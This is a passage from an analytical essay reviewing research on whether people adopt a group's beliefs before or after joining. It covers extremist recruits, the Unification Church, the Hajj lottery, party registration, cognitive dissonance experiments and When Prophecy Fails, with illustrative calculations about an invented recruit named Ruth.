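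In 2011 polls of American Muslims, about 40 per cent did not believe that the American-led war on terrorism was a sincere effort to reduce terrorism, which McCauley takes as a sign that they saw it as a war on Islam. Only about 8 per cent thought violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. McCauley also cites research by the political scientist Stephanie Dornschneider, who compared jihadists with non-violent Muslim activists in Egypt, and violent with non-violent leftists in Germany. In both countries, violent and non-violent people had the same grievances against the government but disagreed about whether terrorist violence was moral or useful.

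This suggests that recruits often have the grievance before they join and learn from the group that violence is the answer. That order would explain why IRA recruits already had opinions that the organization could reinforce. It would also explain why so many of Klausen's offenders looked for jihadist material before they found other extremists, and said they wanted to fight only after finding them. Dornschneider's comparison doesn't prove this order, because the violent activists may have approved of violence before they joined and chosen their group for that reason.

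The figures also depend on which belief counts as ideology. Suppose that 400,000 of the million people in the example share the group's grievance, including 90 of the 100 who join. A researcher who counts the grievance as ideology will report that 90% of joiners already held it, while one who counts only the full doctrine will report that 40% did. People with the grievance join at about 13 times the rate of those without it, so in this example the grievance predicts joining less well than the doctrine does, even though more joiners hold it.

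Many terrorists know little about the doctrine they fight for, and some scholars treat this as a sign that ideology came late or did not matter. Williams cites research on young Europeans who joined the Islamic State in search of delinquency and found a religious justification for it afterwards, and on radicalizing youths in Germany whose knowledge of Islam was very superficial. But a test of religious knowledge mostly measures education. Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslims who held radical opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko report that the terrorists had a simpler, shallower conception of Islam but, unlike the nonviolent radicals, loathed Western society and culture.

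A recruit can know little theology and still have strong political beliefs, as did some of the London bombers whom Neumann discussed. Donald Holbrook examined material that investigators had found in the possession of 57 people involved in 17 Islamist plots in Britain between 2004 and 2017. McCauley reports that 2,196 of the 2,397 publications had ideological content, and that a quarter of these supported lethal violence or denied that their targets had a right to live. The extreme material was mainly about why violence was right and hardly ever about how to carry it out. People with no interest in the ideology probably wouldn't have collected so much of this material. But the investigators found these collections after the plots were under way, and a plotter could have acquired all of his after his friends had recruited him.

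## What do studies that follow people over time or assign them at random show?

Klausen, Munson and most researchers on religious conversion started with people who had already joined a group and worked backwards. Their studies are weak evidence about whether belief came first, because joining a group changes how people describe their earlier lives.

McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, explains how this can happen even when nobody lies. A story makes sense only in light of its ending, so the teller picks out the events that lead to it. A convert's story needs some trouble that conversion put right. It also needs early signs of religious interest to make the ending believable, and if the convert left them out, an interviewer would probably ask about them. The same person would choose different events when applying for a job or petitioning for divorce.

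Converts may therefore date their belief too early. McKinnon cites research on neo-pagans who said they had always been that way, although most had previously been active in other religions. But converts can date their belief too late if they play down their earlier beliefs, and evangelicals have a reason to do this because their conversion stories emphasize newly found belief. Jehovah's Witnesses, by contrast, describe a slow and measured recognition of the truth. Members learn how to tell such stories by hearing one another's, so two groups could report different orders of events just because they tell different kinds of story.

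People who leave a group revise their stories too. McKinnon points out that former members look back knowing that their story ended differently, which makes the new version neither more nor less true than the old one. Suppose Ruth, from the invented example, moves out and gives up the group's teachings. As a member, she might have said that she felt at home with the doctrine from the first Thursday supper. After leaving, she might be embarrassed and say that she only went for the company and never believed any of it. Both accounts would be wrong, since she tentatively accepted the teaching in April and was sure of it by September.

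McKinnon also suggests that Lofland and Stark's conditions for conversion partly describe the structure of a story, with its trouble, search and turning point. This is a serious objection to their claim about acute frustration. It is weaker against their claim about friendship, because a conversion story needs a trouble but not a friend, and because other people can confirm a friendship. McKinnon accepts that later research has largely confirmed that most converts know somebody in the group, and hear its message with that person, before they convert.

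### Guests at the Unification Church's workshops

Ideally, researchers would question people before they had any contact with a group and again at intervals, including everyone who never joined. The Unification Church's residential workshops allowed something close to this in the late 1970s, because guests stayed with members and heard the doctrine before deciding whether to join.

Asking members about their past is a poor substitute for following them over time. For *The "Moonies"*, a psychiatric study published in 1979, researchers gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members of the church. Members reported significantly greater neurotic distress before their conversion, but they still scored below people of the same age and sex on a scale of psychological well-being. The scale measured how they felt at the time of the study, while they reported their earlier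 distress from memory. They may have been very unhappy before they joined, or have learned to describe their old lives that way.

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls tracking more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area during 1979 but had not yet decided whether to join. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

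Barker's figures are strong evidence against the popular belief she set out to test, that the church brainwashed its recruits. They also show that a short stay among friendly believers seldom turns a guest into a member. But her records of these thousand people begin when they agreed to attend the workshop, so they had already met the movement and were willing to listen. They got to know members and heard lectures on the doctrine during the same few days, so the one in ten who joined could have been responding to either.

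Besides attendance figures, Barker collected questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*. She also interviewed members chosen at random, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Members could tell her things they could hardly raise with outsiders, whom they thought satanic, or with fellow members, who might feel bound to report any doubts to the leaders. This probably gave her a better view of what members really believed, though she admits that her presence changed the situation she was studying.

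Her figures on leavers show another problem with interviewing only current members. Suppose 100 people join a group, and 50 of them already believe its doctrine. After two years, 30 of the believers and 10 of the others remain. A researcher who interviews those 40 will find that three-quarters believed before they joined, although only half of all joiners did. Better interviewing would not correct this error, because it occurs even when every member remembers perfectly. If the people who joined without believing were more likely to stay, perhaps because they had made close friends, the researcher would instead underestimate the share of joiners who already believed.

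Barker has since found that a large majority of the first cohort of children born into the movement have left it. They had belonged to it and taken part in its life from birth, far more practice than any workshop could offer. Some may have kept the beliefs after leaving, but years of practice and membership were not enough to keep them in the group.

In the United States, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter gave questionnaires to 104 workshop guests for *Psychological induction into the large group* (1980). He measured how far they accepted the church's creed and how they felt towards people inside and outside the group while they were still deciding whether to join. Seventy-four left after the opening weekend, 21 left later, and 9 joined. Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers.

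The 21 guests who left late are the most informative. They had come to accept the creed about as much as those who joined and felt about as close to the group, but Greil and Rudy reported that they had greater ties outside it. So in this sample, both belief and friendship grew before anyone became a member, and outside ties helped determine who joined. However, nine joiners are too few for much confidence. Guests who stayed longer also heard more of the doctrine, so Galanter could not establish whether they first liked the members or believed the lectures.

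### Catholic Pentecostals and their neighbours

In *Change of Heart* (1977), Max Heirich compared Catholic Pentecostals with similar people and found no significant difference in personal strain. The Pentecostals were more likely to have had friends or other trusted people introduce them to the movement, but such contacts made a large difference mainly among people who were already on some kind of religious quest.

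Heirich questioned the Pentecostals only after they had joined, and his comparison group doesn't remove the bias in their memories. But converts have a reason to exaggerate their earlier troubles and people in the comparison group do not, so this bias should have made the Pentecostals look more troubled. Heirich still found no significant difference, so it is unlikely that unusual strain led them to convert.

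His finding about religious quests is less secure for the same reason. A Pentecostal convert may look back on ordinary curiosity at 20 and call it a search for God, while a neighbour who was just as curious but never converted may have forgotten it. If the finding is right, a friend can bring the message to someone who is already searching but may have little effect on anyone else.

### Eighteen months in a spiritualist circle

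A researcher who joined a new spiritualist group at the same time as its five other members could observe what they did and thought over a much longer period. The group met weekly for eighteen months. All the members knew about the study, and a second researcher checked the first one's interpretations. The organization that ran the group taught that the dead visit the living as spirits and can speak through mediums.

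None of the five held a formal spiritualist doctrine or was a firm sceptic at the start. One was interested in invisible forces in the body. Another had given up the Baptist faith of his childhood and thought there must be something else. A woman whose mother had recently died believed in God but had not attended church since childhood. The researcher learned about these earlier beliefs by asking the members, so this part of the evidence is retrospective, although most members were still undecided when they gave their accounts.

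At first the members listened while the leader channelled messages. Later they had to try it themselves, sitting in a candlelit circle with their hands joined. They also had to give readings to people from outside their group, and the organization encouraged them to do their best even if they felt no spirit was involved. Near the end of the study, the researcher pretended to channel a spirit and then told the group so. The leader insisted that the researcher had a remarkable gift. Afterwards another member confessed that no spirit had been involved in her channelling either, and asked whether any of it was real.

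The two researchers concluded that behaviour came before belief, contrary to the model of conversion they had set out to test. Members took part in the rituals before they accepted the ideas behind them, and those who could not accept the ideas were under pressure to stop. But the researchers also found that the members who converted were those whose beliefs had been closest to spiritualism when they arrived.

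Members could also react to the same experience in opposite ways. The leader's spirit guide gave a woman and a man information that turned out to be false, and both were told that the spirits had been testing them. The woman decided she had passed the test and became a convert. The man found the explanation insulting and left. He still believed that spirits existed, but not that they had been speaking to him.

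Two other members accepted parts of the teaching and drifted to the edge of the group. The published account is inconsistent about the fifth, the woman who had lost her mother. It reports she dropped out when she could not reach her mother's spirit, but later counts her as a convert who stayed and took on more responsibility. She may have left and come back. With only five people, her case considerably affects how often practice seems to have led to belief.

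### Choosing friends and being changed by them

Friends tend to believe the same things, which may be because they influence one another (*influence*) or because people choose friends who already agree with them (*selection*). Observers of small groups can describe how belief and friendship develop, but they have too few cases to separate the two explanations.

Suppose Anna and Ben are classmates who both pray every day and name each other as friends. A single survey can't show how this came about. If an earlier survey found that they were already friends but only Anna prayed, Ben's change looks like influence. If both already prayed but were not yet friends, the friendship looks like selection. A *network panel study* asks every pupil in a school, at least twice, to name their friends and answer the same questions about religion.

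Counting pairs like Anna and Ben would still be misleading, because a great deal can happen between surveys. Ben might have started praying in October, met Anna in November and become her friend by the spring. Friendships also affect one another, since people often befriend their friends' friends. Statisticians deal with this by simulating the months between surveys as a long series of small steps:

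1. The simulation starts from the friendships and religious habits in the first survey.
2. At each step, one pupil has the chance to add or drop a friend, or to become slightly more or less religious.
3. The model gives every available option a score. Separate parts of the score cover selection, influence and other tendencies, such as befriending a friend's friend.
4. The probability of an option is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options.
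5. The researchers adjust the weight of each part until the simulated school resembles the real one in the second survey.

For example, if being equally religious adds 0.4 to the score for a possible friend, a pupil is about 1.5 times as likely to choose that friend as an otherwise identical pupil who is less similar in religion. A separate weight measures how strongly pupils move towards the religious habits of their existing friends.

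Jacob Cheadle and Philip Schwadel (2012) applied this method to small American schools in *The "Friendship Dynamics of Religion," or the "Religious Dynamics of Friendship"?* They found evidence that adolescents tended to make friends with people about as religious as they were and also became more like their friends.

So at least some of the similarity between friends probably comes from influence, but studies that attribute all of it to influence overstate the effect of friends. An important weakness of the method is that it can confuse a friend's influence with someone else's. If Anna and Ben both join a youth group that the survey does not ask about, its leader could make each of them more religious, and the model could count this as an effect of their friendship. Most of these adolescents had also grown up around the religion. A classmate who prays a little more because Anna does is making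 a much smaller change than one of Moon's converts.

### The pilgrimage lottery

People who take up a practice may already differ from those who don't. If a lottery decides who takes part, the winners and losers should start out alike on average in devotion, friendships and everything else, including traits nobody measured.

Pakistan holds a lottery for government places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, because more people apply than the government can send. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 applicants for the 2006 Hajj some months after the pilgrims came home.

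Some people who lost the lottery made the pilgrimage another way, so simply comparing winners with losers would understate its effect. The economists corrected for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share who went. If winning made people 80 percentage points more likely to go and 8 points more likely to hold some opinion, for example, the estimated effect of going would be 10 points.

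Pilgrims prayed and fasted more than they otherwise would have, and relied less on local customs such as wearing amulets. They also became more supportive of women's education and employment and more accepting of other ethnic groups and Islamic sects. Their greater attachment to the practices that Muslims share did not make them more hostile to outsiders, and they were about 22 percentage points more likely to say that people of different religions were equal.

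This is strong evidence that taking part in a religious practice can change beliefs, because the lottery rules out the explanation that more tolerant people were more likely to go. But the pilgrimage combines ritual with travel, preaching and weeks among Muslims from all over the world. Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer thought that meeting other pilgrims was the most likely cause. Pilgrims had learned more about how varied Muslims are but showed little sign of having gained formal knowledge of Islam, which suggests that lessons in doctrine influenced their opinions less than meeting other pilgrims did.

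However, everyone in the study was already a Muslim and had applied to go. The experiment shows how practice can affect the beliefs of people who accept a religion, but not whether it would lead an unbeliever to accept one. Pilgrims also return with a respected title and may feel they ought to give generous answers. The economists judged this new social position a less likely explanation for the changes than contact with other pilgrims.

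### Religious lessons for poor households

In *Randomizing Religion* (2021), Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan assigned religious teaching at random. They worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant organization in the Philippines that ran weekly meetings for very poor households over about four months. The full programme combined lessons on Christian values and theology with lessons on health and earning a living.

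The economists divided 320 communities at random into four groups. One received the full programme, one only the health and livelihood lessons, one only the religious lessons, and one nothing. Comparing the first two groups is especially useful because people in both went to weekly meetings, where they got to know their neighbours. Any difference between these groups should therefore come from the religious part, which included contact with a local pastor as well as the lessons.

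Six months after the programme ended, people offered the religious lessons were slightly more religious than those who were not. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. The group offered lessons also had about 9 per cent higher household income, but did not report being more satisfied with life.

Two years later, the economists could no longer detect the increase in how intensely people practised or felt their religion. But those who had been offered the lessons were still more likely to call themselves Protestant and less likely to call themselves Catholic.

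This result counts against the idea that belonging makes belief steadily stronger, since people who had taken on a new religious label did not stay noticeably more devout as a group. However, the experiment did not directly test whether practice comes before belief. The lessons explicitly taught doctrine from the start, in the company of a pastor and neighbours, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ideas from that of the company. Nearly everyone involved was already a Christian, and moving from Catholic to Protestant is a smaller change than adopting a religion for the first time. Testing practice alone would require assigning people to sing or pray together without explaining why, and few churches would agree to that.

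### A letter about registering with a party

In *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs* (2010), Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and Ebonya Washington came closer to changing affiliation without teaching anything. In Connecticut, only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. Before the February 2008 presidential primary, they surveyed registered voters there who belonged to no party but leaned towards one. They then sent a random selection of these voters a letter explaining that they would have to register with a party to take part. The letter contained no arguments for either party.

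When the researchers surveyed the voters again in June, those who had received the letter were more likely to have registered with a party and to think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Their voting and their opinions of well-known politicians had also come to match more closely the party they had leaned towards in the first survey. On average, Democratic leaners who received the letter had become more favourable to Democratic politicians, relative to Republican ones, than similar voters who did not receive it.

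The order of events is unusually clear here because the researchers measured political leanings before they sent the letters and measured opinions again afterwards. The result suggests that formally joining a party can strengthen existing political views. It doesn't suggest that joining can create views in people who had none, because the researchers chose people who already leaned one way. Ruth was in a similar position when she signed her group's membership book, since she had never thought the idea of past lives absurd.

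Registration may not have been the direct cause either. People who received a letter about the primary may have followed the campaign more closely and asked themselves which side they were on. Those who registered could then vote in the primary, and parties could contact them as members. The letter contained no ideology, but recipients could pick up plenty during a presidential campaign. The experiment is good evidence that the letter changed opinions, but weaker evidence that membership alone did so. Laboratory studies of attitude change can control such influences more closely, but they usually involve much smaller commitments.

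### Decline from one generation to the next

Evidence about people giving up religion might also help show how practice and belief are connected. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Jörg Stolz, Nan Dirk de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) compares older and younger adults in more than 100 countries on whether they attended services, considered religion important and identified with a religion.

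In countries where religious decline is at an early stage, including many in Africa, younger adults differ from older ones mainly in attending services less often. Where decline has gone further, younger adults also say that religion matters less to them. In the countries where it is most advanced, many of them in Europe, they are also less likely to identify with any religion. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues therefore propose that attendance falls first, then the importance people give to religion, and finally religious identity. Some countries do not fit this sequence, particularly formerly communist ones where religious identity has revived.

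Practice can decline before belief across generations without any individual losing them in that order. So although the pattern resembles joining in reverse, it doesn't show that people stop practicing and then lose their belief as a result. For example, a grandmother might go to church every Sunday and consider religion very important. Her daughter might never acquire the habit of going but still think religion is important, and the granddaughter might neither go nor care. A survey of the three would show attendance falling before importance, although none of them had stopped attending or changed her mind.

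Such a family might still support the view that practice matters, since the granddaughter may have grown up without faith because nobody took her to church. But her mother may have stayed home because she doubted what the priest said, though she still valued religion for the comfort it gave other people. Her doubt would then have come first, and the survey would have missed it because its questions covered the importance of religion, not doctrine. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about both their attendance and their beliefs several times as they grew up.

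## How can acting or belonging produce a belief?

The winners of Pakistan's pilgrimage lottery came home with changed opinions, and the Connecticut voters who received a letter about registration became more partisan, but neither experiment established how this happened. Four explanations are common. Newcomers may learn from people they have come to trust, while hearing less from people who disagree. They may depend on the group for so much that doubting it would be too risky. They may change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort of acting against them. Or they may notice what they have been doing and conclude that they must believe in it.

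All four could be at work in the same person, so a recruit who joins first and believes later isn't evidence for one over another. But they lead to different predictions about who will change and when.

### Learning from friends

For Ruth, learning from friends would work like this:

1. She finds that Ellen and the others are kind and sensible about ordinary things, and starts to trust them.
2. They explain the doctrine and answer her objections as she thinks of them.
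3. She sees less of her old friends, so fewer people raise new objections.
4. Most of the people she trusts now hold the doctrine, and it seems more likely to be true.

None of these steps is irrational. Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because someone they trusted told them. The third step is the risky one, because it can mislead Ruth even if nobody lies to her. Suppose 100 members chant for a better job and 30 get one within a year, the same rate as among people who never chant. The 30 tell their stories at the Thursday suppers, while the other 70 keep quiet or have left. Ruth hears 30 success stories and no failures, and nobody points out that people who never chant do just as well.

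If this explanation is right, what Ruth comes to believe should depend on what her friends tell her and very little on what she does. A housemate who listens at supper but never chants should be convinced about as quickly as she is. Her belief should also weaken if someone she trusts just as much argues against it.

Some of the evidence on recruits fits the idea that they learn beliefs from other members. Lester reported that Miss Lee was answering his doubts about Moon's message, and the activists Munson studied gave different reasons in different parts of the anti-abortion movement. But Lester had already turned his life over to Miss Lee, and the activists were taking part as well as listening, so neither case separates the effect of what they were told from the effect of what they did.

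In experiments in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Before they answered, several others in the room, who were secretly working for him, all gave the same wrong answer. People went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often if even one other person answered correctly. Some said afterwards that they had only wanted to avoid standing out, so Asch's figures include outward agreement as well as belief. His participants were also among strangers, whom they had no reason to trust more than anyone else.

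### Commitments that make leaving costly

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in a 1960 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* that people often behave consistently because they have made *side bets*. A side bet links an unrelated interest to a course of action, so that changing course would damage that interest. When Ruth moves into the spare room, her cheap rent comes to depend on her staying in the group. If she takes a job with a member's firm, her wages will depend on it too. Becker thought that side bets often come from taking part in organizations. Ruth need not have thought of the room as a commitment when she accepted it.

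Side bets explain why people stay in a group, but not why they believe its doctrine. A man may work for 20 years at a company he despises because he would lose his pension if he left. Side bets can produce belief only if a person who would lose too much by leaving starts to want the doctrine to be true, and so looks for reasons to accept it and avoids reasons to doubt it.

Charles Laughead, a doctor, described something close to that step in December 1954. He had lost his job at Michigan State University for promoting a prophecy that a flood would soon devastate North America and that flying saucers would rescue believers. On the night the saucers failed to come, he said, "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) quotes the speech from the notes of a researcher who had secretly joined the group. The researcher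 had just told Laughead that he was losing his own faith and begged for help, so Laughead was trying to encourage a friend as well as explain himself.

The side-bet account predicts that commitment depends on what a person would lose by leaving now. If somebody offered Ruth an equally cheap room, an equally good job and equally pleasant company elsewhere, her commitment should weaken, even though the offer gives her no argument against the doctrine. If she had simply learned the doctrine from her friends, the offer should not change what she believes.

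Nobody seems to have tested Becker's theory on a religious or militant group. Most tests concern employees, and their results conflict. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) reports that Cohen and Lowenberg combined 50 studies in 1990 and found little support for the theory, though they also thought the studies had severe limitations, including in how they measured commitment. *Side-Bet Theory and the Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* (2004) used a revised measure in a survey of 202 employees. All seven kinds of side bet in the survey correlated with commitment based on what employees would sacrifice by leaving. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because employees who say they have a lot tied up in a job will also tend to say they would lose a lot by quitting.

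*Life's chances and choices*, a small study of two solicitors, one successful and one not, bears more directly on belief. It examines how people become locked into a career over time. It found some support for Becker, but also found that explaining events to oneself after the fact played an important part in keeping people going. If so, the solicitors persisted partly because of how they explained their careers to themselves, as well as because of what they stood to lose.

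The evidence from religious groups suggests that side bets, the things a member would lose by leaving, are better at keeping people in a group than at making them believe. Some of Balch's recruits who had cut ties with their former lives stayed in Bo and Peep's camp while still having doubts. Most of the first children born into the Unification Church have left it, although they presumably had more family and friends to lose than any convert.

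### Acting against one's beliefs

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, applied it to a person who privately believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite:

1. The person knows what he believes and knows what he said. The two do not fit together, which is a dissonance.
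2. Any reward, threat or other good reason for saying it does fit with having said it. Festinger called this a consonance.
3. The total dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the sum of the dissonances and C is the sum of the consonances.
4. The person can reduce the dissonance by changing his private opinion to match what he said.

If D is 4 and a small reward makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a large reward raises C to 4, the ratio falls to 0.5. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that people change their minds most when the reward was barely enough to make them act. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale for measuring D and C. The side-bet theory makes a different prediction about a member whose comfortable salary comes from the group. He has a lot to lose by leaving, so he should be firmly committed. But according to dissonance theory, the salary gives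 him such a good reason to say what the group wants that he has little need to believe it.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant had not come in, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The next participant was actually an undergraduate who worked for the researchers. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

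| Group (20 students in each) | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Told nobody that the tasks were fun | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 to say so | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 to say so | +1.35 |

The students who were paid less liked the tasks more, as the theory predicted. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and independent raters judged the students paid $20 to be, if anything, slightly more persuasive. This is evidence against the rival explanation that the lower-paid students had worked harder at sounding enthusiastic and talked themselves into liking the tasks.

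The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded another 11 students. Seven of these were from the $1 group, including two who told the woman that the tasks were really boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. Excluding students like these could have raised the $1 group's average, since those who would not lie probably disliked the tasks more than most.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

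Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt instead of how much they were paid. Someone who agrees to write an essay against his own view has less of an excuse than someone ordered to by the experimenter, so he should change his mind more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with only ten people in each group.

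At nearly all the laboratories, the students learned that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group was given the same task but was reminded that taking part was completely voluntary, and had to agree before starting. A third group agreed to write about other policies the university should look into. Most students had rated their opinion of the rise at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and all rated it again after writing.

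| Group | Average opinion afterwards | Average change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to argue for the rise | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Told to argue for the rise | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Chose to write about something else | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Writing against their own view changed the students' attitudes. Those who chose to argue for the rise ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else. But having a choice made no detectable difference to their attitudes (a standardized effect of −0.03), even though students who were given one felt freer to refuse, with an average rating of 6.50 out of 9, against 4.44 for those who were told to write.

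The shift was also small. Students who argued for the rise moved only about half a point more than those who wrote about something else, and on average they were still firmly against it. The group that wrote about something else also became less hostile to the rise, perhaps because most students had started so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly move down.

Vaidis and colleagues also asked the students how they had felt while writing. Both groups that argued for the rise reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the group that did not, which fits dissonance theory. But among the students who had chosen to argue for it, those who reported more discomfort were less favourable to the rise afterwards. The students who most disliked the idea may have found the essay most unpleasant and also changed their opinions least. This seems more likely than that changing their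 opinions had relieved some students' discomfort, because the ratings were of how they felt during the writing, not after it.

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why the two groups changed equally. In reply, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, pointed to nine earlier studies in which the low-choice groups had felt even freer, yet researchers had taken the results as support for the theory. They accepted that their experiment does not refute dissonance theory as a whole. But they also reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind and found that groups averaged about 17 people and that no study had registered its analysis plan in advance. Studies that small can easily produce impressive results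 by chance, particularly if researchers tend not to publish the failures.

A simpler explanation for the new experiment's results is that students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of them fairly good. Vaidis and colleagues call this *self-persuasion* and could not rule it out. It would apply to many recruits. When Ruth hands out leaflets at the station, passers-by ask her questions, and she has to come up with answers. If practice changes her mind mainly by making her think up arguments, chanting should change it much less than leafleting does.

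### *When Prophecy Fails*

Festinger's best-known example of dissonance outside the laboratory was the group to which Charles Laughead belonged. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a flood due on 21 December 1954. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers, and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). According to the book, the members had made little effort to win converts before the date. When no flood came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members then eagerly sought publicity, supposedly because persuading others that they had been right could relieve their dissonance.

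Kelly compared this account with the researchers' own notes, which had only recently become available in Festinger's papers, and with UFO magazines of the period. He argues that the book is wrong about what happened before, during and after the failure:

- **Before:** Martin's messages had been telling her since April to spread the news, and Laughead's announcement of the flood appeared in a magazine in September. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".
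- **During:** The members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He returned after Laughead's speech and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened at once, and only then wrote the message about the flood being called off.
- **After:** The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled do not defend the prophecy.

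The first two points are very damaging to the theory. It depends on recruiting having increased after the prophecy failed, but the notes show that recruiting was already vigorous before then. And if Martin recovered her faith because a man she thought holy told her that he had recovered his, learning from trusted people explains her recovery at least as well as dissonance does.

Kelly's claim that the members simply stopped believing is less well supported. He acknowledges that they kept their belief for several days, and he found no record that either Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Martin told the magazine that she had never really expected the saucers, but she had sent her followers out into the back garden to meet them, so she was changing her account of what she had believed to fit what had happened. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted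 instead. Kelly treats both remarks as retreats, which they are, but they are also the kind of reinterpretation that dissonance theory would predict.

Other groups do not support the book's prediction about recruiting either. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that did not start seeking converts after its prophecy failed, and a 1983 study by Balch and others of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Martin's followers also believed in the flood before they gave anything up for it, so even if the book were accurate, it would explain how people keep a belief but little about how Ruth acquired one.

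### Inferring a belief from one's own behaviour

Dissonance theory also fits Ruth badly because she never disbelieved in past lives, so chanting did not contradict anything she thought. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory fits her better. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, quotes its two main claims. The first is that people learn their own inner states partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. The second is that when their inner cues are weak or unclear, they are in the same position as an outside observer, who can only go by their behaviour.

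A calculation with invented figures shows how such an inference works. Of 100 people like Ruth, 10 believe the group's doctrine, so an observer who has not yet seen what any of them does would put the probability that a given person believes at 0.1. Believers attend the meetings with probability 0.9. Non-believers attend with probability 0.2 if nobody presses them to come, and 0.8 if friends and housemates press them hard.

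| | Little pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who attend | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Non-believers who attend | 18 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Share of those attending who believe | 9 of 27, or 0.33 | 9 of 81, or 0.11 |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. With little pressure, the probability that somebody who attends is a believer is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.33. With strong pressure, the 0.2 becomes 0.8 and the probability falls to 0.11.

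If Ruth sees herself attending freely, her estimate of the probability that she is a believer more than triples, but if she knows that people pressed her to go, it hardly changes. Attendance is evidence of belief only to the extent that believers are more likely to attend than non-believers. They are 4.5 times as likely to attend without pressure, but only 1.125 times as likely with it. If pressure made everyone equally likely to attend, attendance would not be evidence of belief.

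Pressure weakens Ruth's inference only if she notices it. Suppose she thinks she goes every Thursday because she wants to, when in fact the whole house would ask where she had been if she didn't. She will then put her chance of going without belief at 0.2 instead of 0.8, and overestimate how much she believes. She also shouldn't count every Thursday as new evidence. Two independent visits would raise the estimate from 0.1 to about 0.69, but her visits are not independent if she goes to all of them for the company.

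Self-perception can also explain the Stanford result. A student who praised a dull task for $20 can attribute the praise to the money, while one who did it for $1 may conclude that he must have enjoyed the task a little. But this explanation requires the students to underestimate how easily they were persuaded. Only one student refused the job at $1 and two at $20, so a dollar and a request from an embarrassed experimenter were enough to persuade nearly anyone. An observer who knew this would have inferred almost nothing about either group's enjoyment from what they said.

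Self-perception and dissonance theory both predict that people change their opinions less when they have a good outside reason for acting, so the lack of any effect of choice in the 39 laboratories counts against both. The theories differ over discomfort, which is essential to dissonance but has no role in Bem's self-perception theory. Vaidis and colleagues therefore take the discomfort their students reported as evidence against self-perception. That discomfort shows that arguing against one's own view is unpleasant, but it did not seem to drive the change in opinion, so some students may still have changed their minds in the way Bem described.

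Researchers once hoped to decide between dissonance theory and self-perception theory by reminding people of their original opinion. They expected dissonance theory to predict that a reminder would make people change more, because the conflict with their behaviour would be more obvious, and self-perception theory to predict that they would change less, because they would have a clearer inner cue. Two experiments in the early 1970s produced opposite results, and Greenwald showed that each theory could have predicted either one. Under dissonance theory, a reminder might also strengthen the original opinion so that it resists dissonance. Under self-perception theory, it might also make the new behaviour more revealing, just as a priest known for opposing abortion seems more convinced than other marchers when he joins a march in favour of it. Greenwald concluded that measuring attitudes alone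 could never decide between the theories, though physiological measures might.

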